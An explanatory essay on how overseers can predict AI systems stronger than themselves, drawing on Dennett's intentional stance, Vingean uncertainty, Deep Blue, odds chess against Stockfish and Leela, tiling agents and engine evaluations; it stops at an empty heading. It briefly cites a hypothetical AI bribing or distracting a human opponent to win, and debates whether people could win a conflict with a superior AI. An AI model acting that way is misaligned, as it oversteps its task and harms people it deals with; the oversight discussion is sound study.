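# Predicting a stronger AI by its goals: what a capability gap means for oversight

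## Three ways to predict a machine, and which of them survive a capability gap

A chess engine is a program that searches through chess positions and evaluates them, and the best engines today play far above any human. Suppose a club player must approve an engine's moves in a serious game. At move twenty, the engine proposes giving up a rook for no visible gain. The player spends ten minutes looking for the point of the sacrifice and doesn't find it, but must still decide whether to approve the move. Approving only moves that make sense to a club player would reduce the game to a club player's level and lose the benefit of using the engine, while approving every move would provide no oversight.

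People who supervise AI systems stronger than themselves are in much the same position. In AI safety, an overseer is the person, or weaker AI, that must approve, correct or reward a system's work. The capability gap is the difference in skill between the overseer and the system at a given task. Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems accurately. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. Interpretability, a neighbouring field, studies what goes on inside a neural network, partly in the hope that overseers could predict a system's behaviour from its workings. Whichever approach they use, overseers need some basis for predicting what the system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett classified the possible bases in 1971, using a chess computer as his example.

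### Dennett's opponent at the chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined a person playing against a computer and trying to predict its next move. He described three strategies, or stances, that the person might adopt.

An opponent who knows the program can take the design stance and work out the computer's reply to any move by following the program's instructions himself. His prediction depends on what each part of the computer is for and assumes that each part does its job, whatever it is made of. Dennett's everyday example is the typewriter bell, which rings as the carriage nears the margin if the typewriter is working. If a component of the computer has burnt out, the opponent's prediction will be wrong, and he could not have learned of the fault from the program.

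Predicting a breakdown requires the physical stance, which applies the laws of nature to the machine's actual physical state. In principle, this could also predict a chess move, by tracing the input energies through the computer until type struck paper and printed the move. Dennett thought this labour would be pointless and herculean because there would be too many variables for any calculator to handle. He observed that people reserve the physical stance for computers with an obvious fault, such as being unplugged.

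Both stances are forms of mechanism-based prediction, which means predicting a system from its program, its physical make-up or, in a neural network, its weights (the learned numbers that determine what the network computes). By 1971 neither was practical for the best chess computers, which, according to Dennett, had become too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance. An overseer today can predict an engine's move exactly by running a second copy of the engine, but this doesn't help the club player with the rook, because the copy only produces the same proposal.

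What remained for Dennett's opponent was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human adversary, and this is the intentional stance. The opponent ascribes to the computer certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), certain constraints (the rules and the starting position) and certain information about the state of the game. Then he asks what the most rational move would be, given all that, and predicts that the computer will make it. He takes on one more assumption here than he needed for the design stance. The machine must work as designed, and the design must also be optimal, or near enough, for the goals in question. A program with a blind spot in the endgame will therefore falsify the forecast although nothing in it has malfunctioned. (The philosopher Stephen Stich later pressed a similar complaint about people, who often reason badly.)

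So each step away from physics saves work but adds a way to be wrong. Dennett illustrated the saving in *Real Patterns* (1991) with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and any other cell is off. That rule is the whole physics of the grid, so predictions from the physical stance are always right. Patterns in the grid can, in principle, form a computer that plays chess against itself. An observer who sees only cells has to calculate a few trillion of them through a few hundred thousand generations to predict the next move. An observer who recognises a chess player only has to work out what white should do, but may be wrong if the program plays badly or if stray debris drifts in and wrecks the computer mid-game.

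### The forecast that a weaker player loses, and the one that remains

To work out what white should do, one must be able to find a good move. Dennett states this condition in the 1971 paper, but it is easy to miss at the end of a long sentence listing reasons why an opponent may fail to frame a good prediction. The opponent may not know what goals or information the computer has, or the goals and information may not single out one best move. Or, as Dennett puts it, perhaps "I simply am not so good as the computer is" at generating the best move from what is given.

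This was a modest concession in 1971, when strong human players still beat the best programs. By 2007, when Dennett returned to the subject in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games*, machines played better chess than any human, so the concession applied to everyone. Dennett introduced the intentional stance as a method for predicting an opponent's next move. Used that way, it fails once the machine plays better than the person predicting it, which is when an overseer would want it.

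Prediction from goals still partly works across a capability gap, because a forecaster who cannot make a step forecast may still be able to make an outcome forecast. A step forecast predicts the particular actions a system will take, while an outcome forecast predicts the result it will bring about, whatever actions lead there. Another of Dennett's examples from 1971 shows the difference, though he used it for a different purpose. He wrote that if you ask a thousand American mathematicians how much seven times five is, more than nine hundred will answer thirty-five. Dennett could predict their answer because he could do the calculation himself. If the question were instead a routine exercise in a branch of mathematics the forecaster had never studied, he could not predict what the mathematicians would write, but he could still bet that most of them would get it right. He would still assume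 that they wanted to answer correctly and were competent to do so, even though he could not do the calculation himself.

The club player cannot predict the engine's next move but can predict the result of the game. AI safety writers call this combination Vingean uncertainty. Someone who knows a system's goal and has a fair estimate of its competence can forecast the result without knowing the means it will use.

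Dennett came close to saying so himself ten years later, in *True Believers* (1981). He granted that the intentional stance often fails to pick out a single chess move, but pointed out that it narrows a large number of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen plausible ones. This helps less across a capability gap than it sounds, because the club player has to draw up the shortlist and may well leave out the rook sacrifice. Dennett added that nobody can foresee a stockbroker's exact trades, though one may be quite sure that this broker will not buy utilities today. He counted the missing detail as a strength, because a forecast that doesn't specify how something gets done stays true however it gets done. A broker might order 500 shares of General Motors with any of indefinitely many finger movements and tones of voice, and the market responds to all of them in the same way.

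His best illustration is a contest between an Earthling and a Martian who can compute the path of every particle. Both listen as Mrs Gardner takes a telephone call in her kitchen. From her half of the conversation, the Earthling gathers that the caller will be home within the hour, is bringing the boss to dinner and will buy a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop on the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian reaches the same prediction through an enormous calculation, which includes the car braking at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision. To a Martian who lacked the idea of belief and desire, the Earthling's success would look like magic.

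The story shows that a forecaster can predict an outcome without working out the steps that lead to it, and can do so as well as a vastly better calculator. It is weaker evidence about oversight than it might seem, because the capability gap is between the two forecasters, the Martian and the Earthling. The person whose arrival they predict is an ordinary human who drives home and buys wine much as the Earthling would. The story therefore doesn't show whether such forecasts hold up when the system being predicted is the more capable party. Chess is one of the few fields with good records on that question.

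### Putting a number on the result

Chess players have used a numerical outcome forecast for decades. The Elo rating, which takes its name from the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two players gives the expected score. If the stronger player's rating exceeds the weaker player's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

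E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss nothing. Two equal players can each expect 0.5. A player rated 100 points higher can expect 0.64, and one rated 200 points higher can expect 0.76. A 400-point difference gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, and an 800-point difference gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. The ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's grows tenfold with every 400 points. Because draws count half, an expected score of 0.91 over a hundred games might mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

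The formula contains no positions, openings or moves, so a person who has never learned how the knight moves can apply it as well as a grandmaster can. It also implies that a club player facing an opponent 800 points stronger can forecast the result with much more confidence than one facing an equal, even though the stronger opponent's moves will be harder to foresee.

The formula has limits as a model for oversight. Ratings summarise past games within one pool of players, so they can't be compared across pools that haven't played each other. Statistical tests have also found that weaker players win more often than Elo's original model predicts, so its predictions for large rating gaps call for some caution. A deeper limitation is that the formula accounts for competence but not goals, so it works only if both players are trying to win. If a grandmaster has taken a bribe to lose to a much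 weaker player, a forecaster who relies only on the rating difference d will confidently predict the wrong result. Tournament players are usually trying to win, but an overseer may be unsure what a system is trying to do. The overseer can then infer from the system's competence only that it will probably achieve its goal.

### Whether an engine has a goal at all

*Chess bots do not have goals*, an essay from an online AI-risk forum, argues that a forecaster should not ascribe a goal to a chess program at all. After training, a chess bot receives no reward for winning and no feedback when it loses. It has no record that the boards it receives come from the same game. If the opponent makes an illegal move, the bot neither protests nor cheats in return. It does not set traps suited to weak opponents or look for more games to win. The essay grants that the bot optimises winning, or something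 close to it, among legal moves. But very many different goals would lead to the same legal moves, and only a few of them would look like trying to win once the bot could act in the wider world.

Dennett answered the general form of this complaint in 1971. He defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour can be explained and predicted by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Calling these an information store and goal specifications instead changes neither the calculation nor the forecast. Someone playing a chess computer can refuse to predict it this way and, in Dennett's phrase, "accept its checkmates". Writers on AI alignment give a similar reply. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* ascribes wants to an AI "in the behaviorist sense" if it keeps turning back towards some target whatever obstacles it meets, and makes no claim about its inner states. People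 don't think an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

Ascribing goals to a system is informative only if it helps us predict something we couldn't already predict. Dennett made this point in answer to his own objection that goals can be ascribed to anything, even the lectern in his lecture room. One could describe the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. But this adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its desires to fit. Ascribing a goal to a chess engine does add predictive power, since someone who knows only the rules of chess has no idea who will win, and learns a good deal from being told that one side is a strong player trying to win. *Agents and Devices*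 (2018) develops Dennett's contrast into a formal comparison of how well behaviour is described as an agent's or as a mere device's. In a set of simple experiments, the agent description fitted some behaviours better and the device description fitted others better, so a system's behaviour can at least count against calling it an agent.

Whether an engine that passes really has a goal is a separate dispute. In 1981 Dennett held that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) concludes more cautiously from his criterion that the stance's usefulness is at least good evidence of real agency. An overseer can leave this open. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett for AI safety readers, makes the more relevant point that how well the stance models a system is objective, but relative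 to what a given observer can model. An engineer who can follow a thermostat's circuit doesn't need to ascribe desires to it, but a club player needs to ascribe them to the engine because he can't follow its calculation.

Dennett and the sceptical essay *Chess bots do not have goals* hardly disagree about chess, since the essay accepts that "trying to win" explains a bot's moves very well. They do disagree about behaviour outside chess, and Dennett's reply is not much help there. In the discussion below the essay, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued that chess programs are safe because they have so few possible outputs that one could list and check them all beforehand, and that the absence of goals has nothing to do with it. That may be right about chess, but it gives an overseer no way to tell which of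 the many goals that fit a system's past behaviour will also fit its behaviour in a new situation.

Every system can be read as pursuing some goal, so the fact that a particular system can be read this way is no evidence of anything by itself. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that such a reading always exists in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They consider a theorist who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, which is far more than any overseer knows. The theorist may ascribe to the system any combination of a supposed environment and a success condition, provided that the system's behaviour maximises the probability of success in that environment. At least one trivial reading is always available, because any behaviour is optimal in an environment where success is certain whatever the system does. Usually there are several readings. The result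 depends partly on the theorist's freedom to vary the system's supposed beliefs along with its goal. A forecaster who may assume that the engine has the actual position on the board right can rule out some fanciful readings, but not all. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) reaches the compatible result that, even if an AI system is assumed to be competent and to act optimally, its observed behaviour only narrows its conduct in new environments to a range.

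Dennett thought that more observation would not always remove the ambiguity. In *Real Patterns* he imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the beliefs and desires of a third, Ella. Both predict her well over the long run and treat their misses as noise, yet Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett argues that if she does, this doesn't show that Brown's interpretation was better, since Jones can attribute his one failure to noise just as Brown did when Ella ordered the wrong dish. This may be defensible as a thesis about the nature of belief, but it is unsatisfying for someone who has to act on one of the two forecasts, because an interpreter with a good average record can still be wrong in the one case that matters. Dennett allows that enough detail about Ella beforehand might have settled the question, but using such detail means returning to the design or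 physical stance, and a wide capability gap may have made those unavailable.

How much of this an overseer has to worry about depends on what they already know. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing two helps determine the third. A dog almost certainly wants unattended food, so its actions reveal where it believes the food is. A language model's desires and beliefs are both uncertain, so many different combinations of them could explain its actions. A chess engine's goal is known from the rules of the game, at least while it is playing chess.

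## Deep Blue and a random copy: forecasting the result without the moves

In 1997 IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, after losing to him the year before. None of its programmers could have beaten Kasparov or predicted the machine's next move. But they knew it would try to win, and they had good reason to think it would play well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used their situation to explain Vingean uncertainty in a series of articles for Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. Arbital's *Deep Blue* article notes that modern programs play much better chess with much less computing power, but the argument applies equally to them.

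### Why a weaker player cannot call every move

The word "Vingean" comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a mind greater than a human one. The editor John Campbell turned it down with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be as clever as such a character to know what it would say and do.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also states that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. If somebody could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, that person could play those moves against Kasparov and do as well as Deep Blue did. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue must be unable to predict its move in at least some positions. Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee all its moves when they made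 it play better than they could.

This means a weaker player can't predict Deep Blue's move in every position, but they may still predict it in most. A club player would guess many of Deep Blue's moves correctly but would still lose to Kasparov by playing their guesses, because one bad move can lose a game.

An observer who predicts single moves fairly well is still very unlikely to predict a whole game. Suppose the observer gives a 30% chance to each of the 40 moves Deep Blue makes, taking the opponent's replies as given. The observer then gives the whole sequence a probability of 0.3^40, or about 10^−21. Even at 90% per move, that probability is only 1.5%. But the observer can still forecast the result if Deep Blue is rated 800 points above its opponent, because the Elo formula then gives it an expected score of 0.99.

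Coin tosses produce a contrast like the one between 10^−21 and 0.99, so the contrast alone doesn't show anything special about intelligent players. Someone who tosses a fair coin 40 times has about one chance in 10^12 of predicting the whole sequence, but can be 99.9% sure of getting between 10 and 30 heads. Many sequences lead to much the same total, just as many chess games end in a win for the stronger player. But the forecast of the total number of heads follows from the odds on each toss. Yudkowsky invented a second chess player to show that the forecast of Deep Blue's result does not follow from the observer's odds on each move.

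### The same odds on every move, and the opposite result

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with a second player, RandomBlue. On each of Deep Blue's turns, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. These probabilities can be well calibrated without showing any insight. If there are 20 legal moves and the observer gives each one 5%, moves given 5% will be played 5% of the time. RandomBlue picks its own move at random, using the probabilities the observer assigns to Deep Blue's moves in the current position.

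On any given turn, the observer makes the same prediction for both players. If the observer gives Deep Blue a 30% chance of castling, RandomBlue castles with 30% probability. Yet the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and to have a decent chance against RandomBlue. In the extreme case where the observer gives every move a 5% chance, even a child could beat RandomBlue, because it would be choosing its moves uniformly at random.

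A small example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose there are three possible moves, A, B and C, of which one wins and the other two lose. The observer can't work out which one wins, but puts the chances at 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. The observer is also sure that Deep Blue will find the winning move. Those three figures are therefore the observer's forecast of what Deep Blue will play, and RandomBlue draws from them too. Deep Blue is certain to win, whichever move that takes. RandomBlue wins only if its draw happens to land on the winning move, and the chance of that is

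0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38

If a game contained ten turns like this, RandomBlue would get through all ten about once in 16,000 games, while Deep Blue would get through them every time.

Deep Blue's choice depends on which move is good, and RandomBlue's doesn't. The observer's list of probabilities leaves this out because it shows only how likely each move is. The observer forecasts the result from a separate belief about how Deep Blue chooses.

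An observer who could calculate everything would not need this separate belief. Suppose the observer in the example gains unlimited computing power and finds that B is the winning move. The observer now assigns B a probability of 100%, so RandomBlue picks B every time and wins as surely as Deep Blue does.

The same is true of whole games, because the moves of a game settle its result. An observer with unlimited computing power could list every possible game, multiply together the probabilities of the moves in each, and add up these products for the games Deep Blue wins to get its chance of winning. The calculation for RandomBlue would use the same probabilities and give the same total, so a consistent observer would have to forecast the same result for both. Real observers, including every human overseer, can't do this calculation because there are too many possible games. They lack logical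 omniscience, the ability to see every consequence of what one already believes, and the two opposite forecasts are reasonable only for someone who lacks it.

### What a surprising move should do to the forecast

Suppose a club player facing the machine thinks its best move is a quiet knight retreat, which would give it a 60% chance of winning. The player thinks a rook sacrifice would cut that chance to 10%, but the machine plays the sacrifice.

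If the machine is RandomBlue, it has randomly drawn a bad move that the player was right to consider unlikely. The player should now put the machine's chances of winning at 10% and expect to beat it sooner than before.

If the machine is Deep Blue, the player should expect to do worse than before. Deep Blue calculates a value for each move and plays the highest, so it must have valued the sacrifice above the retreat. The player may have overrated the retreat, but the sacrifice also had to score higher than every other legal move, and the player is more likely to have underrated one move than to have overrated all the rest. The machine's chances are therefore probably better than 60%. The player had given this move the same low probability in both cases, but should revise the forecast in opposite directions.

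The advice for Deep Blue assumes that the machine works, but a sufficiently strange move is also evidence that it doesn't. Suppose the player is 99% sure that the program is sound and allows a 1% chance that a fault is making it pick at random among 30 legal moves. The program then makes a strange sacrifice. The player thinks a sound program would make it once in 1,000 such positions, whereas a faulty one would make it once in 30. The player should now put the chance of a fault at about 25%, and can't tell from the move itself whether it is brilliant or the result of a fault. Kasparov reportedly mistook a Deep Blue move caused by a bug for a sign of great depth.

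Whether an overseer should take a stronger system's baffling action as good or bad news depends mostly on how well established the system's competence was beforehand. If the system has won thousands of games, the overseer should usually assume it has found something the overseer missed. A fault is a much more serious possibility when the system is new.

### Where exact prediction is still possible

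Vinge's principle applies to people predicting without machine aid. Arbital puts this condition in brackets, but it matters because anyone with a second copy of the engine could run it to predict the moves. One reader of the article objected that a person could in principle carry out Deep Blue's computations on paper, and wondered whether this meant that the machine was only faster than people and no better at chess. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. A person working through one position a second, without sleep, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. The reader is right that this makes the principle depend on a time limit, but overseers also work under time limits.

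Forced moves are another exception. A king in check may have only one legal move, and then a beginner can predict Deep Blue's move with certainty. An obvious recapture is nearly as easy to predict. The principle doesn't apply at all to small, closed games. An adult who knows noughts and crosses can already play it perfectly, so no machine can play it better. But a domain is closed only if the system can't act outside it. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* warns that a machine tasked with beating a particular human at noughts and crosses might bribe or distract the opponent, and knowing perfect play doesn't help predict that.

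Yudkowsky also considers a case in which the system's goal is unknown. People who found a giant alien machine might recognise superconducting cables in it and conclude that its makers wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. They would know something about the means and a great deal about the makers' competence. A forecaster can also guess a goal from past results. If a system's various actions have kept producing one easily described outcome, the forecaster can reasonably expect that outcome again, even without being able to predict the next action. This is how most people would come to know that Deep Blue plays to win. Here too, though, many different goals may fit the same record.

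### Playing without a queen

Even when a player's goal is known and its skill is enormous, a forecast can go badly wrong if it ignores the starting position. Players of unequal strength sometimes even out a game by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, which is called giving odds. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, rated about 1100, tried this against Stockfish 14, a leading engine with an estimated rating of 3549. With all the pieces on the board, the Elo formula gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million, and titotal thought the real chance was probably lower.

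Without its queen, Stockfish lost almost every game to titotal, who played safely and exchanged pieces whenever possible. By the usual point values, titotal began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, an advantage of 30%. Once all the bishops and knights had been exchanged, the count was 27 to 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish had few pieces left with which to set up a trick. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, titotal broke even, but found it much harder to play against Stockfish without one rook, even though a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. A rook starts in the corner and usually takes no part until late in the game, so titotal was in effect playing the opening on level terms. Against Stockfish without a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win.

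An Elo forecast that ignored the missing queen would have been wrong by a factor of about a million. No simple correction works, because the value of a piece depends on who is playing. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimated that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is around International Master level (the title below grandmaster), and about 600 when the weaker player is rated 1800. Among average eight-year-olds, he estimated perhaps 50, because they give away pieces so often that one more makes little difference.

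titotal's results might suggest that nobody could lose to an engine with a queen missing, but they were results against an engine designed for ordinary chess. A team of volunteers has since adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on a neural network, specifically to give odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that a human now needs to be close to International Master strength just to break even in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes, against Leela without its queen. At rook odds, Leela has a large plus score against some of the best players in the world.

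| Odds given | Engine | Opponents | Engine's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Stockfish 14 | titotal, rated about 1100 | lost about 90% |
| Two bishops | Stockfish 14 | titotal | lost about 50% |
| Rook | Stockfish 14 | titotal | lost about 2% |
| Rook | Leela | club players and masters, average 2166, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | Leela | grandmasters in the world's top 50, average 2714, mostly at 3 minutes each plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |

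In the slow games, played in Jerusalem in November 2025, nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by the chess site Lichess using Stockfish. Some players lost with 90% or more. In a later blitz challenge (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026), Leela gave up its queen in return for only a knight. Several grandmasters and nine International Masters tried for the prize, but only Jeffery Xiong outscored Leela, 20 to 14. Fast time limits help Leela a great deal. Kaufman, who ran the challenge on his home computers, expected its results to get noticeably worse with every minute added to the clock.

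Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, shows why an ordinary engine does so badly here. He had an engine play without its queen against a fixed opponent and varied how many positions it searched before each move. With the usual search method, it won 23% of games at 100 positions, 35% at 800 and 25% at 20,000. The more this method searches, the more it assumes that the opponent will find the best replies, and against those a player without a queen loses whatever it does. Deeper search therefore gives the engine little reason to prefer a line in which a human would probably go wrong. Joshi's version searches the opponent's replies only up to a set limit, then keeps sampling them in the proportions found so far, even if some turn out to be blunders. It still searches its own moves as deeply as before. In effect, the engine plans against an opponent who looks only briefly at each position. It won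 37%, 58% and 82% of games at the same three settings, and the change gained the Leela bots about 150 rating points against humans online.

Both versions of the engine were trying to win. They differed in what they assumed about the opponent, and that decided whether extra computing power helped or hurt. Dennett's recipe asked for a system's information as well as its goals, and the odds games show that an outcome forecast may need both. The Leela bots supply another example. Their settings assume an opponent good enough to score 50% at the given odds, so when the opening goes well for the human they often allow an early draw by repetition. Weaker players take the draw. In Jerusalem this helped Leela to a better performance rating against titled players than against the field as a whole. Someone who knew only that Leela was very strong and wanted to win would not have predicted that it would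 let weak opponents off so easily. (Joshi's method also weakens one complaint in the sceptical essay on chess bots, that they don't set traps suited to weak opponents. Some now come close to doing so.)

titotal drew a lesson about AI risk from the Stockfish games. People sometimes argue that humanity could not expect to win a conflict with a much more intelligent AI, just as an amateur can't expect to beat a grandmaster, and titotal replied that an amateur can beat even Stockfish with an extra queen. Arbital, by contrast, expects a sufficiently superhuman AI to be able to win from a position of great material disadvantage. The odds games support titotal on the general point that some handicaps are too large for any amount of skill. They also show how unreliable it is to estimate that handicap from a system that nobody had designed to overcome it. An extra queen was plenty for a player rated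 1100 against Stockfish, and in blitz it is barely enough for an International Master against Leela. titotal accepts that chess is a poor guide to how large an advantage people would need in the real world, where hidden information, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side.

### Approving a successor without knowing what it will do

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its exact moves when they decided whether to run it against Kasparov. According to *Vingean reflection*, an article on the forum LessWrong, they could justify the decision because they understood how the program searched through possible continuations. They therefore had an abstract but well-founded belief that it was trying to win and would reason effectively toward that goal. Vingean reflection means reasoning this way about a system whose exact outputs one can't predict. It becomes a pressing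 problem if an AI system designs its own replacement or rewrites its own code. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how a self-improving system could reason reliably about its future versions.

The standard theory of rational choice can't easily express the problem because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, it assumes logical omniscience. For a logically omniscient agent, knowing that its future self will act rationally is the same as knowing exactly what its future self will do. Such an agent would also expect Deep Blue and RandomBlue to get the same result. Vingean reflection and Vingean uncertainty make sense only if the theory allows for agents with limited powers of calculation.

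In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff began work on a theory of such agents, which they called tiling agents. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it will not want to remove it from itself or its successors, so the property repeats over time like tiles across a floor. Under Vinge's principle, the agent doesn't know what actions its successor will take, so it can't approve them one by one. It has to establish something general, such as "every action the successor takes will be safe".

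The early work ran into the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved the action safe, and it is deciding whether to hand over to a faster successor bound by the same rule. The AI can prove that the successor will take only actions it has proved safe. To prove that those actions are safe, the AI must also prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor reasons from the same axioms, the AI must therefore prove that whatever it can prove itself is true. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 prevents this. Any formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. A system that could prove this for every S would be useless, because it could prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1.

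An AI of this kind can't approve a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does because, as *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* explains, a mathematical system can prove only weaker systems sound. The AI could hand over to a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could hand over only to a still weaker one, which is the opposite of what self-improvement should achieve. The problem isn't limited to the first tiling papers. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief also become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two new logics that avoid this.

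*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) separates permission for one particular action from general permission for a second agent to act. General permission is much harder to give, because the first agent has to vouch in advance for every judgement the second might make. The problem becomes manageable again if the second agent may only think and the first keeps the power to act. Similarly, a system that can't certify all its successor's future proofs can still check any one proof the successor hands over. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes a similar requirement for programs that modify themselves, that each modification come with a proof. Amin thinks progress in software verification and language models has made the idea worth reviving. An overseer can rely on such proofs only where someone can define "safe" precisely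 enough to prove it, and few tasks outside mathematics and software come close.

Human overseers rarely ask for proof. The club player trusts the engine because it nearly always wins, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to this kind of probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this observation, which they credit to Stuart Armstrong. They consider an agent that chooses whatever it expects to turn out best. The agent knows it will follow the same rule later, but not what it will choose. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It therefore trusts its later self in roughly the way Vinge's principle requires.

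The proof makes demanding assumptions. Each modification may change the agent's response to only one situation, whereas retraining a neural network can change its responses to everything at once. The agent's estimate of how well its later choice will turn out must also be at least as high as it would be if the agent already knew which action it would choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and admit that it comes close to breaking the Vingean principle. They expect tiling theorems to need much more work before they can offer much practical advice about when to trust an AI system. For now, an overseer has to rely on cruder estimates such as an Elo rating, which gives the average result over many games but not the quality of the next move.

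## Engine-assisted chess: acting on advice nobody at the board can follow

An engine estimates how good the next move is, which an Elo rating doesn't measure. It gives its user a recommended move, a line of play and an evaluation. The line, known as the principal variation, consists of the best moves the engine has found for both sides. The evaluation is a number that estimates who stands better and by how much. The club player who couldn't see the point of the rook sacrifice could look at all three, and would probably get more from the evaluation than from the line.

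### The evaluation as a forecast

Engines usually express the evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. At +100, White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn. At −100, Black has the same advantage. Stockfish can also give the evaluation as an outright forecast. If it projects that White would win w and draw d of 1,000 games continued from the position, White's expected score is

(w + 0.5d) / 1000

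With 400 wins and 500 draws per 1,000 games, the expected score is 0.65. Unlike an Elo forecast, this figure accounts for the position but not the players, and the odds games showed that a forecaster needs to consider both.

*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) corrects Stockfish's evaluations for weaker players. Keren had Stockfish play itself at a reduced strength of 1500 Elo, recorded its evaluation at each move number, and fitted a curve from the evaluations to the results. The corrected forecasts covered a wider range at move 30 than at move 5, when weak players still have most of the game left to lose an advantage. People can check these forecasts, like Elo ratings, without knowing chess.

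The correction holds only for the players it was fitted to. When White had a corrected forecast of 0.75 at move 30, the weakened engine scored 0.81 on average, but people rated 1500 to 1520 on Lichess scored 0.64. With the same forecast at move 15, the engine scored 0.67 and the humans 0.58. Keren attributes the gap to human calculation errors and time pressure. Part of the difference may arise because Lichess players and Stockfish's strength settings belong to different rating pools. Either way, a club player with a promising evaluation can expect a worse result than the evaluation indicates, unless the engine also plays the rest of the game.

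### How hard the recommended line is to find

The line of play an engine shows with its recommended move often doesn't help the user understand that move. It includes only one reply to each move, but the reason for a sacrifice may be what would happen after the replies the opponent rejects. The user might never have found even the moves it does show.

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, tried to measure this difficulty. He starts with the gap Δ between the engine's evaluations of the best and second-best moves. The larger the gap, the easier it should be to see which move is better. The chance that a player picks the best of the two is

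p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

Here Δ₀ represents the player's skill at spotting the better move, and a smaller value means more skill. Barthelemy sets it at 100 centipawns for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. If the best move is better by 50 centipawns, a beginner finds it 62% of the time, an intermediate player 73% and an expert 99%.

He then follows the line for eight half-moves, four by each side, and multiplies the eight chances together. If every gap is 50 centipawns, a beginner has a 2% chance of finding the whole line, an intermediate player 8% and an expert 95%. The variation entropy is the same probability expressed in bits:

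S = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈)

The entropy of a line is near 0 if its moves are forced and 8 bits if every choice is a coin toss. Barthelemy takes 4 bits, equivalent to 16 equally likely outcomes, as about the most a person can manage. He bases this loosely on psychological research that found people most comfortable with 2 to 3 bits.

Barthelemy applied the measure to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. With the beginner's setting, average entropy stayed between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game. At 6.5 bits, the chance of finding the whole line is about 1 in 90. The expert's average began at around 4 bits, fell in the middlegame and rose again in long endgames. For beginners and intermediate players, the recommended line usually exceeded 4 bits even when one side was several pawns ahead. For experts, such lines were common mainly when the position was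 within a pawn of equality, but 64% of all positions were that close.

The games in this study came from some of the world's best players. No beginners took part, and "beginner" is just a value of Δ₀ in a formula. The formula also treats a choice between two equally good moves as very hard, although a player loses nothing by choosing either one. Entropy therefore measures how hard it is to reproduce the engine's line, which can be much harder than keeping the advantage. Still, the study supports Barthelemy's complaint that two positions with the same evaluation can differ greatly in how hard they are to play. He would like engines to report a line's difficulty along with its evaluation.

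A user who can consult the engine after every move doesn't need to find the line themselves. The difficulty of finding it matters when the user can no longer consult the engine and has to continue from a position they may not understand.

### What one or two engine moves are worth

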